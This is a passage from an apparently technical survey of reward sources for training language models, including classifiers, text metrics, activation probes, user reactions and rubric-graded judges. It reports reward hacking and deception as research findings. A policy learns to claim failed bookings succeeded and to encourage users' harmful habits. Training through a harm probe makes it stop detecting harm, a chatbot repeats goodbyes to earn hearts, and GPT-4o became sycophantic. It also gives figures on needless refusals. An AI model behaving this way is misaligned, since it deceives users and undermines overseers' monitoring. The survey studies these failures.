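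This comparison favoured the model trained on human choices, since the same labelling service supplied both the training choices and the final judgements. Even so, the result is not surprising, because the classifier was trained only on reviews, and a positive product review has little in common with a happy scene in a novel beyond some vocabulary.

The form of the reward matters too. Ziegler and colleagues used the classifier's log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability it gives to "positive". Putting this into the formula for the ideal policy gives

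$$\pi^{*}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Two continuations that are equally likely under the starting model might score p = 0.9 and p = 0.999, and a reader might call both cheerful. Their odds are 9 and 999, so with log-odds as the reward, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring one 111 times as often at β = 1 and about 12,000 times as often at β = 0.5. If the reward were p itself, the factor at β = 0.5 would be only 1.2. The log-odds reward therefore mostly pushes the policy to make the classifier more certain about text that is already positive.

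Using log p as the reward, with β = 1, has a much milder effect. The ideal policy is then equivalent to filtering the starting model's outputs, keeping each one with probability p.

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, an essay posted online in 2022, reports that a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT model for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the text ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the story got there by a reasonable route, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

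The essay presents this as a rough retelling of an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and was one of Ziegler's co-authors, and includes no samples or measurements. It is also unclear from the essay whether the reward model had learned from reviews or from people's choices. The team tested only prompts from a collection of fiction.

Still, one would expect this behaviour from the formula. A weak sentiment model may well be more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The reward also measured only how positive the text was, not whether it suited the prompt, so one subject could score highest for every story. A reward for answering a user's question is less prone to this problem, because different questions need different answers.

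### Word overlap and entailment

Text metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE need only a reference text, not a classifier. BLEU measures the share of short word sequences in an output that also occur in the reference, while ROUGE usually measures the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output. Anyone can recompute the scores by hand, but neither metric measures meaning. If the reference is "The dose is 5 mg, not 50 mg", a summary that swaps the two numbers gets a perfect score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words.

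Ziegler and colleagues found that people often preferred summaries from a model with a lower ROUGE score. On news articles, a model trained by imitation had an average ROUGE score of 31.1, against 28.7 for a model trained on 60,000 human comparisons, yet labellers preferred the second model 80% of the time. On Reddit posts, the scores were 11.9 and 11.2, and labellers preferred the second model 97% of the time. Those labellers may have been rewarding copied sentences, so the result doesn't show that their preferences were a better measure of quality than ROUGE.

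Developers had largely abandoned such metrics by the time of InstructGPT, perhaps too early. *BLEUBERI* (2025) finds that BLEU agrees with human preferences about as well as strong reward models do on general instruction-following data. The method selects instructions that are hard for the model and runs GRPO on them with BLEU as the only reward. Across three base models and four benchmarks, the trained models were competitive with ones trained against a reward model, and human evaluators rated their outputs similar in quality.

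Using BLEU as a reward requires good reference answers, which often come from another language model. Much of the judgment about quality is then made by whatever produced the references, and training on BLEU loosely imitates them. This is a worthwhile tradeoff when references are plentiful. But when many quite different poems would satisfy a request, overlap with one of them says much less about quality.

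An entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one passage follows from another, can catch some errors that word overlap misses. Developers can use it to reward factual consistency in summaries, with the probability that the article entails the summary as the score. Swapping the two doses should lower that score even though every word matches. The model doesn't need a reference summary either.

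But many useless summaries are entailed by the article, such as a copy of its opening sentence or a remark too vague to be false. The policy that Ziegler's team trained, which copied whole sentences, would probably have earned a high entailment score. An entailment reward therefore needs to be combined with a reward for covering the main points, or the policy can improve its score by writing less.

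### Probes on a model's activations

Researchers have recently looked for a ready-made scorer inside the language model. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a claim is false. Developers have mostly used probes for monitoring. Using one as a reward makes sense if the activations contain information that the model fails to express when asked directly.

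In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried this on hallucinations, or false claims, in long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B-IT. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, first searched the web and labelled the claims in these answers as supported or not, and the team trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict the labels. During the policy's training, one probe located the claims in an answer and another flagged those likely to be false. The policy then chose whether to keep, retract or correct each flagged claim, and other probes scored its retractions and corrections.

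The reward was the probe's score multiplied by two grades, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, which the original Gemma generated as text. The probes used for the reward took as input the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma as it processed the policy's text, so the policy could affect its score only through the words it wrote.

The system reduces hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of that come from the policy writing more accurately on its own. The policy achieved this gain while making almost as many checkable claims per answer as before training (63.4, compared with 63.6). Another 13 points come from the retractions and corrections themselves, and the remaining 35 come from inserting them into the answer as the model writes it, which makes the rest of the answer more cautious. The system also uses probes after training, to flag claims and to choose the best of 32 attempts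 at each repair. With the same monitoring and insertions, the untrained Gemma already reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so the work is stronger evidence for probes as monitors than as rewards.

Cost is the clearest advantage. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of training would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini as the scorer, compared with about $3,800 with the probes. The probes also did better than Gemma's own written grades. When each method was used to select the best of 256 attempted repairs, the repairs selected with the probes succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often.

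A probe still needs labels, so this is a looser kind of reuse than using an existing toxicity classifier. The probe uses the model's existing representation of the subject, which lets a very small classifier learn from less data. The evaluation also has a weakness that Peng and colleagues avoided. Gemini labeled the probes' training data and then graded the final answers with much the same prompts and tools, so any error it makes consistently would appear as success. The team audited samples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

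A model trained against a probe may also learn to evade it. Whether this happens seems to depend heavily on how training uses the probe's score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared two ways of using a probe that detects harmful answers. It measured the probe's accuracy as the probability of ranking a harmful answer above a safe one, where 0.5 is chance.

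A policy gradient uses the probe's score only as a number attached to a finished output. Used this way, the probe kept an accuracy of 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.87 when training included no penalty for harm. Training can instead differentiate the probe and pass the gradient back through the model's layers, which specifies exactly how to change the activations to lower the score. With this method, accuracy fell to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. After 400 updates on one model, Mistral, it was 0.30, so the probe was ranking harmful answers below safe ones.

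The model still contained the information, since new probes trained on the altered activations recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 0.83 to 0.87 on Mistral. The original probe could no longer detect that information, and moving it to another affected layer did not help. A developer who wants to train on a probe and also use it as a monitor should therefore avoid passing gradients through it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and leaves its probe out of training, using it only to examine the trained models.

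An accurate probe can also fail as a reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write practice tasks and uses a probe on a frozen model to rank those that pass a validity check. Good accuracy and calibration on held-out examples did not guarantee successful training, because a probe may give nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes, leaving GRPO with little to learn from but noise. This problem is easy to check for with any reused scorer before training, by sampling outputs from the starting policy and measuring how much their rewards vary.

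Other projects read a reward from the model with even fewer added components. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two of them. SWIFT uses hidden states to choose the best of several outputs, and LaSeR guides reinforcement learning with a score the model produces at its last token.

### What a reused scorer brings with it

Reusing a classifier reduces labelling but seldom eliminates it. The labels came from the comic itself, but the researchers still needed crowd workers to test whether the classifier worked on other text and whether the trained policy had improved. The same classifier can also serve several projects. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) used the comic-trained model to steer agents that carry out tasks in text-based environments.

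Readers can also inspect the source of the standard by reading the strips or the dataset, which *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) released with the magazine's permission. Reading all 1,387 sentences would show which behaviour the comic approves of, but not which features of a sentence the trained network responds to. It would also make it obvious that these are the norms of one American magazine, and accuracy tests cannot determine whose norms a scorer ought to encode.

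A reward built from an existing classifier inherits the classifier's limits. Frazier and colleagues note that their classifier reads one sentence at a time, so it cannot account for earlier events. "He took the money from the drawer" might describe a theft or a shopkeeper closing up for the night, and training on the score does not reward a policy for making clear which is meant. They also warn that swapping the labels would produce a scorer that rewards antisocial behaviour, and the same training method would work just as well with it.

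The concept may also be much narrower than the quality the developer wants. A story in which everyone behaves well can be dull, repetitive or irrelevant to the prompt and still satisfy the comic's standard. Prasad and colleagues multiplied their probe's score by the grades for legibility and topic, so that a repair could not earn a high reward on the probe alone. Each added grade covers a fault somebody anticipated, and is one more scorer whose reliability the developer has to check.

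## Scoring models trained on ratings, demonstrations and user reactions

When no existing classifier measures the quality they want, developers can collect data and train their own reward model. Besides comparing outputs, people can provide this data by rating an output on several qualities, marking incorrect sentences, writing a good answer, or tapping a heart icon under a reply they like.

### Ratings on named attributes

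A rating model can predict several ratings at once, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a well-known example, ArmoRM. They took Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, and replaced its output layer with a linear layer that returns one number per attribute. The loss is the squared error, added up over the attributes:

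$$\mathcal{L}=\big\|W^{\top}f(x,y)-a\big\|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-a_i\big)^2$$

Here f(x, y) is the list of numbers that the language model computes at the last token of the output, W holds the weights of the new layer, and a_i is the rating on attribute i. ArmoRM has 19 attributes from eight datasets. The team trained only W, which made the task a linear regression that ran on a CPU.

Developers often convert such ratings into comparisons, which discards both the reason an output scored badly and the size of the gap.

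Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so something has to combine the attributes. Fixed weights are too rigid, because safety matters a great deal for a request about explosives and hardly at all for a sum. ArmoRM uses a small gating network, which takes the prompt and returns weights g_i(x) that are never negative and add up to 1:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\big[\,r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\,\big]$$

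The subtracted term corrects for length. Most attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, so any such weighting would have favoured long answers. The team set each λ_i so that the corrected attribute had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This is sensible, but the correction holds only for outputs like those in the dataset, and a policy may start to write quite different ones during training.

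ArmoRM's gating network learns its weights from comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss, which lets the overall score level shift between prompts. Suppose typical answers get 4 for coherence and 2 for depth. If the network puts most of the weight on coherence for one prompt and on depth for another, scores will be near 4 for the first and near 2 for the second, even if the answers are equally good. So although ArmoRM fits absolute ratings, its final scores are comparable across prompts only to the extent that the attributes share a scale.

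ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The comparison-trained model that supplied its frozen layers scored 83.6, and a rating model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM was trained on much more data, including ten comparison datasets for the gate, so the ratings explain only part of its performance.

Some newer reward models are still trained on comparisons. According to the survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Skywork-Reward uses the Bradley–Terry loss on curated pairs, and its successor trains on a large filtered collection of preferences. Nvidia's Nemotron reward model predicts five attributes instead. The bigger change is that many recent reward models, such as RM-R1 and J1, write out an analysis before giving a preference or a score.

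### Errors marked in the text

An overall score for a long answer does not show which sentence was false. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked workers to mark errors in answers that a small language model had written from supplied passages. They marked irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text and claims that were false or that the passages did not support, and they noted missing information.

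The team trained one reward model for each type of error. The relevance model classifies each sub-sentence and returns +1 for no error and −1 for an error, and the factual model does the same for each full sentence. Completeness is a property of the whole answer, and that model learned from comparisons, which the team derived from the marked omissions. The reward at token t is

$$r_t=\sum_k w_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[t=T_j^k\big]\,R_k(x,y,j)\;-\;\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

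where T_j^k is the last token of segment j for error type k, w_k is the weight of that error type, and the last term is the KL penalty for choosing token a_t after the text so far, s_t. Each reward arrives at the end of the segment it concerns, so a false third sentence no longer counts against the first two.

Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four outputs, whereas writing an answer took about fifteen. Workers agreed more about each type of error than about which output was better. The final policy improved modestly. Workers preferred the policy trained with error labels in 30.5% of cases, preferred the one trained on overall comparisons in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.

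A second experiment isolates the value of location better. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, as the scorer. One version gave a single reward at the end. The other gave a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused. If P is the toxicity score, these rewards add up to

$$\sum_j \big[P(y_{<j})-P(y_{\le j})\big]=P(\varnothing)-P(y)$$

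because all the intermediate terms cancel. Apart from a constant, the total is the same as in the single-reward version, and only the timing differs. Yet average worst-case toxicity over four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.081 with sentence rewards, compared with 0.130 with a single reward, and the text was more fluent too.

Rewarding individual segments creates a new bias towards length. A sentence copied from the passages is almost certain to be factual, so each additional one earns +1. When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. When they removed the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages. The three rewards offset one another, and the balance depended on weights the team had picked by hand.

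### Process reward models

Process reward models apply the same idea to reasoning and grade each step of a solution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common form of the reward:

$$r_t=\log q(z_t\ \text{is correct}\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_t)$$

where z_t is step t and q is the model's estimated probability. If each q is the true chance that the step is right given that the earlier ones were, the rewards add up to the log-probability that the whole solution is sound. Ten steps at 95% each give 60%. But if the policy presents the same argument as five longer steps, and the model still gives each one 95%, the total rises to 77%. A policy can therefore gain by changing where its steps begin and end.

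Getting the labels is the main difficulty. The dataset PRM800K is the classic source of human labels for steps, and *GRAIL* (2026) notes that models trained on such labels beat models that grade only the outcome, but are hard to scale. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaced the human labels with sampling. A language model continues the solution N times from a given step, and the label for that step is the share of continuations that reach the known answer:

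$$R(z_{\le t})=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[y_j=y^{*}\big]$$

If six of eight continuations succeed after step 3 and only one succeeds after step 4, step 4 probably contains a mistake. But the label measures how likely this particular model is to solve the problem from that point, so a wrong step gets a high label if the model usually corrects it, and a valid step in a very hard problem may get zero. Yang and colleagues report that labels of this kind can be worse than those from people or language-model judges, though filtering for agreement between methods helps.

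Researchers have tried even cheaper sources of step scores. Some methods infer them from labels on final answers alone, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the resulting scores often fail to locate the error. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute a confidence score for each step from three statistics about how a mixture-of-experts model routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks. They then train a separate model to predict this score by regression. Using that model to choose which step to redo improved average results by 1.4 to 1.7 points over the best rival method across five language models.

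Deng and colleagues rescale each statistic in that regression target to run from 0 to 1 within a solution, so even a flawless solution has low-scoring steps. This is harmless for finding the weakest step, which is how they use the scores, but it would make the scores a poor reward for comparing whole solutions.

Many current process reward models write a rationale before judging a step, as general reward models now do. They are still learned models, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic errors, for instance by writing steps that only look plausible. As a precaution, Posterior GRPO, a method for code by Yang and colleagues, adds the reward for good reasoning only when the final program is correct.

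### Demonstrations

A demonstration is an answer that an expert wrote. Developers mostly use demonstrations for imitation, where the model continues only text that the expert began, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, cite a classic result that the bound on expected mistakes grows with the square of the sequence's length under imitation, but only linearly if the learner trains on its own attempts with an expert's corrections.

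Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is near-optimal, and then trains the policy on its own outputs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to work by Ng and Russell in 2000 and describes its use in guiding self-driving vehicles.

As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out, the problem has no unique solution. A reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour optimal, including the expert's. The KL penalty narrows the choice. If the expert's distribution p_E is the ideal policy from the first section, the reward must be

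$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{p_E(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+c(x)$$

Demonstrations, like comparisons, don't determine the amount c(x). They don't determine the scale of r either, since doubling both r and β leaves the ideal policy unchanged. More seriously, a dataset often has only one demonstration per prompt, which is very little evidence about p_E. If the expert's answer is correct and brief and opens with a greeting, a reward for any one of these traits fits it, and preference labels are ambiguous in the same way.

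To fit a reward model r_φ, we can write the log-probability that the ideal policy gives to the expert's answers and differentiate it with respect to φ:

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big]\Big)$$

Each update raises the scores of expert answers and lowers those of the policy's answers. The policy then trains on the new scores, and the two steps alternate.

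In a common version, a classifier D estimates the probability that an answer came from the expert, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). For a perfect classifier, this equals log p_E − log π, where p_E and π are the probabilities of the answer under the expert and the policy. The reward is positive for answers that the expert writes more often than the policy does. Once the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere and the reward is zero. The classifier has to keep changing during training, because a frozen copy would only measure how the expert differed from an outdated policy.

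*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) found training unstable when the critic judged answers one at a time, partly because the critic can only guess when the policy is good. Its method, RARO, shows the critic an expert's answer and the policy's answer together and lets it declare a tie. RARO therefore still uses comparisons, but nobody has to label them because the expert's answer counts as the winner. It beat the best verifier-free baseline by 13.7 percentage points on an arithmetic puzzle and 8.2 on general mathematics. In poetry, with GPT-5 as the judge, its win rate against the expert poems was 19.1 points higher than the best baseline's.

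This approach is typically biased towards the expert's style. A classifier can often distinguish expert solutions by their phrasing or layout, and a policy trained on its score will copy those features before its reasoning improves. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) counter this by adding the policy's own solutions that reach the expert's final answer to the positive examples, and expert solutions with inserted errors to the negative examples. The resulting reward beat imitation in seven of nine settings when they picked the best granularity for each. It also located reasoning errors with up to 86.1% accuracy.

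Scoring every token was much less reliable than scoring only the last one. One 7-billion-parameter model answered 85.8% of school mathematics problems correctly with last-token scoring, 70.1% with imitation, and 38.4% with every token scored. The method also requires final answers that can be matched, which makes it close to using an answer checker. It would be hard to apply to essays.

Still, an expert's demonstration may include an idea that the policy would never have produced, whereas a comparison only ranks outputs that already exist.

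### Users' reactions

Users of a chatbot produce labels for free, and they know what they wanted, which a hired annotator has to guess. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the heart icon, or "love" reaction, in Meta's AI chatbot. They chose it because it was clearly positive, common enough to collect at scale, and more closely associated with users coming back than a thumbs-up was. The model, P[Love], estimates the probability p that a reply receives a heart. With ℓ = 1 for a heart and 0 for none, its loss is the cross-entropy

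$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\ell\log p-(1-\ell)\log(1-p)$$

Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% in a training set of one million examples. A missing heart is weak evidence that a user was dissatisfied, since nearly all satisfied users leave none.

The labels are also unpaired. Each concerns one reply in one conversation, so the model may credit the reply for a heart that reflects the user's mood or the topic. To measure the effect of losing pairs, Han and colleagues took a comparison dataset, kept one output from each pair and trained on the resulting yes-or-no labels. Accuracy at ranking pairs fell by only 3%, which suggests that the unpaired format does little harm. However, those labels came from annotators who had seen both outputs, whereas users never see both.

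P[Love]'s average score predicted the change in hearts in live tests well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained on P[Love]. The team then used it as a reward, alongside models for helpfulness and safety, and tested three policies on at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on P[Love] | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
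|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is about 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. The helpfulness model learned from comparisons, so its zero is arbitrary, and the 4% and 16% losses of helpfulness that Han and colleagues report mean little as percentages. The gap in scores is more informative, because under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 0.25 on a prompt means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time.

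The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and training messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user kept writing, and both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. P[Love] also gave lower scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

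A model can learn worse behaviour when users can't see what it did, or when they like advice that harms them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The simulated users disliked hearing about errors, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked a therapy chatbot to approve of their harmful habits, and it learned to encourage those habits.

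When only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement, the policy learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed little change. Language models played all the users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the experiment shows what a policy can learn from this reward, but not how often it would learn it in a real product.

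### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A milder example soon came from a real product, ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI monitored the release over the weekend and by Sunday considered the behaviour unacceptable. It changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

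The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of this reward from that of the other changes.

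Changes that pass their tests separately can fail together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, and two changes each add 0.12 to the flattering reply. With either change alone, the honest reply still leads by 1.0 to 0.92, and training favours it. With both, the flattering reply leads by 1.04 to 1.0. Under GRPO, the flattering reply's advantage then goes from negative to positive, and the narrow margin makes no difference.

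OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. However, the trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which partly repeated the feedback the model had trained on, so it was poorly suited to revealing the model's flaws. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the evaluation and trial results were favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

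In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply felt at the time, and advice to quit a job on impulse may feel very good at first even if the user later regrets taking it.

Most of the changes that OpenAI then announced concern testing. It added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when live trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. The only training changes it promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* were to refine its core training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI did not say in either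 statement that it would stop using thumbs ratings as a reward, and in the fuller account it still described the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

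## Written rules and rubrics graded by a language model

Reward models trained on ratings, demonstrations or heart reactions infer a standard from examples. Developers can instead write the standard down and have a judge, a language model that grades outputs, apply it. If the policy learns to flatter people, they can add a rule against flattery without collecting new labels. Training still requires a numerical reward, and methods differ mainly in how they derive it from the written standard. The judge may compare two outputs, answer a list of yes-or-no questions, or give one overall grade.

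### Constitutional AI

The best-known early method uses the written standard only to produce comparisons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles called a constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the team fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge chose between them using one principle drawn at random.

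The label for each pair is the judge's probability for each answer, which carries more information than a plain choice. If the judge gives the first answer 0.8 and the second 0.2, the loss for that pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-0.8\log\sigma(\Delta)-0.2\log\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

The loss is smallest when the gap between the two scores, Δ, is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, so a less certain judge produces a smaller gap. The team trained a reward model on these labels for harmlessness and on people's comparisons for helpfulness, then used it to train the policy.

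The policy in that last step never trains directly against the constitution. The reward model takes only a prompt and an output as input, and it has learned the principles from the judge's choices. If the developers change a principle, they have to relabel the pairs and retrain the reward model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) raise two more objections in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what harm is. A reward model can also fail to learn detailed rules, because the labelled pairs have to cover every rule in the right proportions.

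### Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to control details such as the tone of a refusal, which human labels had not let them do. In one experiment, some labellers ranking answers about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. The team's method, Rule Based Rewards, uses the judge during reinforcement learning itself and asks it very narrow questions.

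The team split its policy on unsafe requests into propositions that are true or false of an output, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "complies with some part of the request". A prompted language model answers yes or no to each, and its probability of "yes" becomes a feature φᵢ(x, y). Rules then rank combinations of propositions. When the right response is a refusal, one with a brief apology and no criticism is ideal, one that criticises the user is worse, and an answer with the forbidden content is worst.

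The reward adds these features to the score of an ordinary reward model, which the team had trained on human comparisons of helpfulness:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y)=R_{\text{help}}(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

N is about 20. The weights have to be large enough to overrule the helpfulness score when an answer is unsafe, but not so large that nothing else counts. To find them, the team had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, deliberately including good, flawed and unacceptable ones. The rules ranked the four, so no person had to compare them. The fitting step then minimises a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which the rules place y_a above y_b:

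$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better answer's total score is at least 1 higher than the other's. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to full instructions for a burglary and 0.5 to a refusal. Before fitting, with all weights at zero, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the fitted features add 1.0 to the refusal and subtract 1.5 from the instructions, the refusal totals 1.5, the instructions total 0.5, and the loss is zero. The helpfulness model's scores have no fixed zero point, but that doesn't matter here because both answers respond to the same prompt. The weights suit only the helpfulness model they were fitted to, so replacing that model means refitting them, which takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

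For comparison, the team trained another model on human safety labels. Labellers who knew the policy well rated four answers to each prompt on a scale of 1 to 7, and the team turned the ratings into comparisons for the reward model. Researchers then graded the final models' answers without knowing which model had produced them.

| Reward | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
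|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With the rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally. The model trained on human labels was the safest, and it fell short of the highest F1 only because it refused about 15% of harmless requests. A developer who considers unsafe answers much worse than needless refusals might still choose it. The models ranked the same on safety when tested on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. OpenAI's moderation model passed 73.7% of answers from the helpfulness-only model, 95.9% from the model trained with the rules and 99.0% from the model trained on human labels.

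The human labels also had to be fixed, because the first model trained on them refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the labelled harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The team added refusals by hand, and the table shows the corrected version. A judge that applies a rule during training can penalise any needless refusal the policy produces, while a reward model can do so only if its data contained similar cases.

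Rules are easier to correct, but they require a capable grader. Mu and colleagues' largest grader matched their own labels for 93.6% of propositions, and the next largest matched 74.8%. With smaller graders, the trained policy stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests. They needed only 518 hand-labelled answers to tune the grader's prompts. They expect the method to work less well for tasks such as writing a good essay, where it is hard to know in advance which propositions matter.

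### Rubrics as Rewards

The propositions in Rule Based Rewards are the same for every request of a given type. A medical question usually needs its own criteria, such as the correct dose of a particular drug. A rubric lists such criteria for a single prompt. The word comes from education. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) borrows that field's distinction between holistic rubrics, which give one overall judgement, analytic rubrics, which score several qualities, and atomic rubrics, which consist of yes-or-no items.

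Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used atomic rubrics to train a policy. A rubric has k criteria. The judge returns c_j = 1 if the output meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is that criterion's weight:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight puts short and long rubrics on the same scale. If the only criterion is that the final answer must match a known one, and its weight is 1, the formula returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. In terms of the formula, then, a verifiable reward is a one-criterion rubric. However, a judge may grade the same answer differently each time, while a string comparison always gives the same result.

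The team also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single grade from 1 to 10. With 16 outputs per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, this takes 16 judgements per prompt, compared with 120 when the judge grades each criterion separately. The single grade also performed best in the experiments, but it doesn't show which criterion lowered the grade or how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

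Language models wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, working from each question and a reference answer. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. The medical test was HealthBench, 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science test was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. In the main baseline, the same judge gave a grade from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Giving one overall grade with a rubric beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms. The gain over a judge that had seen the reference answer was small. Four generic criteria, applied to every prompt, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

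A smaller experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, which makes it easier to see where the gains came from.

| What the judge had when it gave its grade | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
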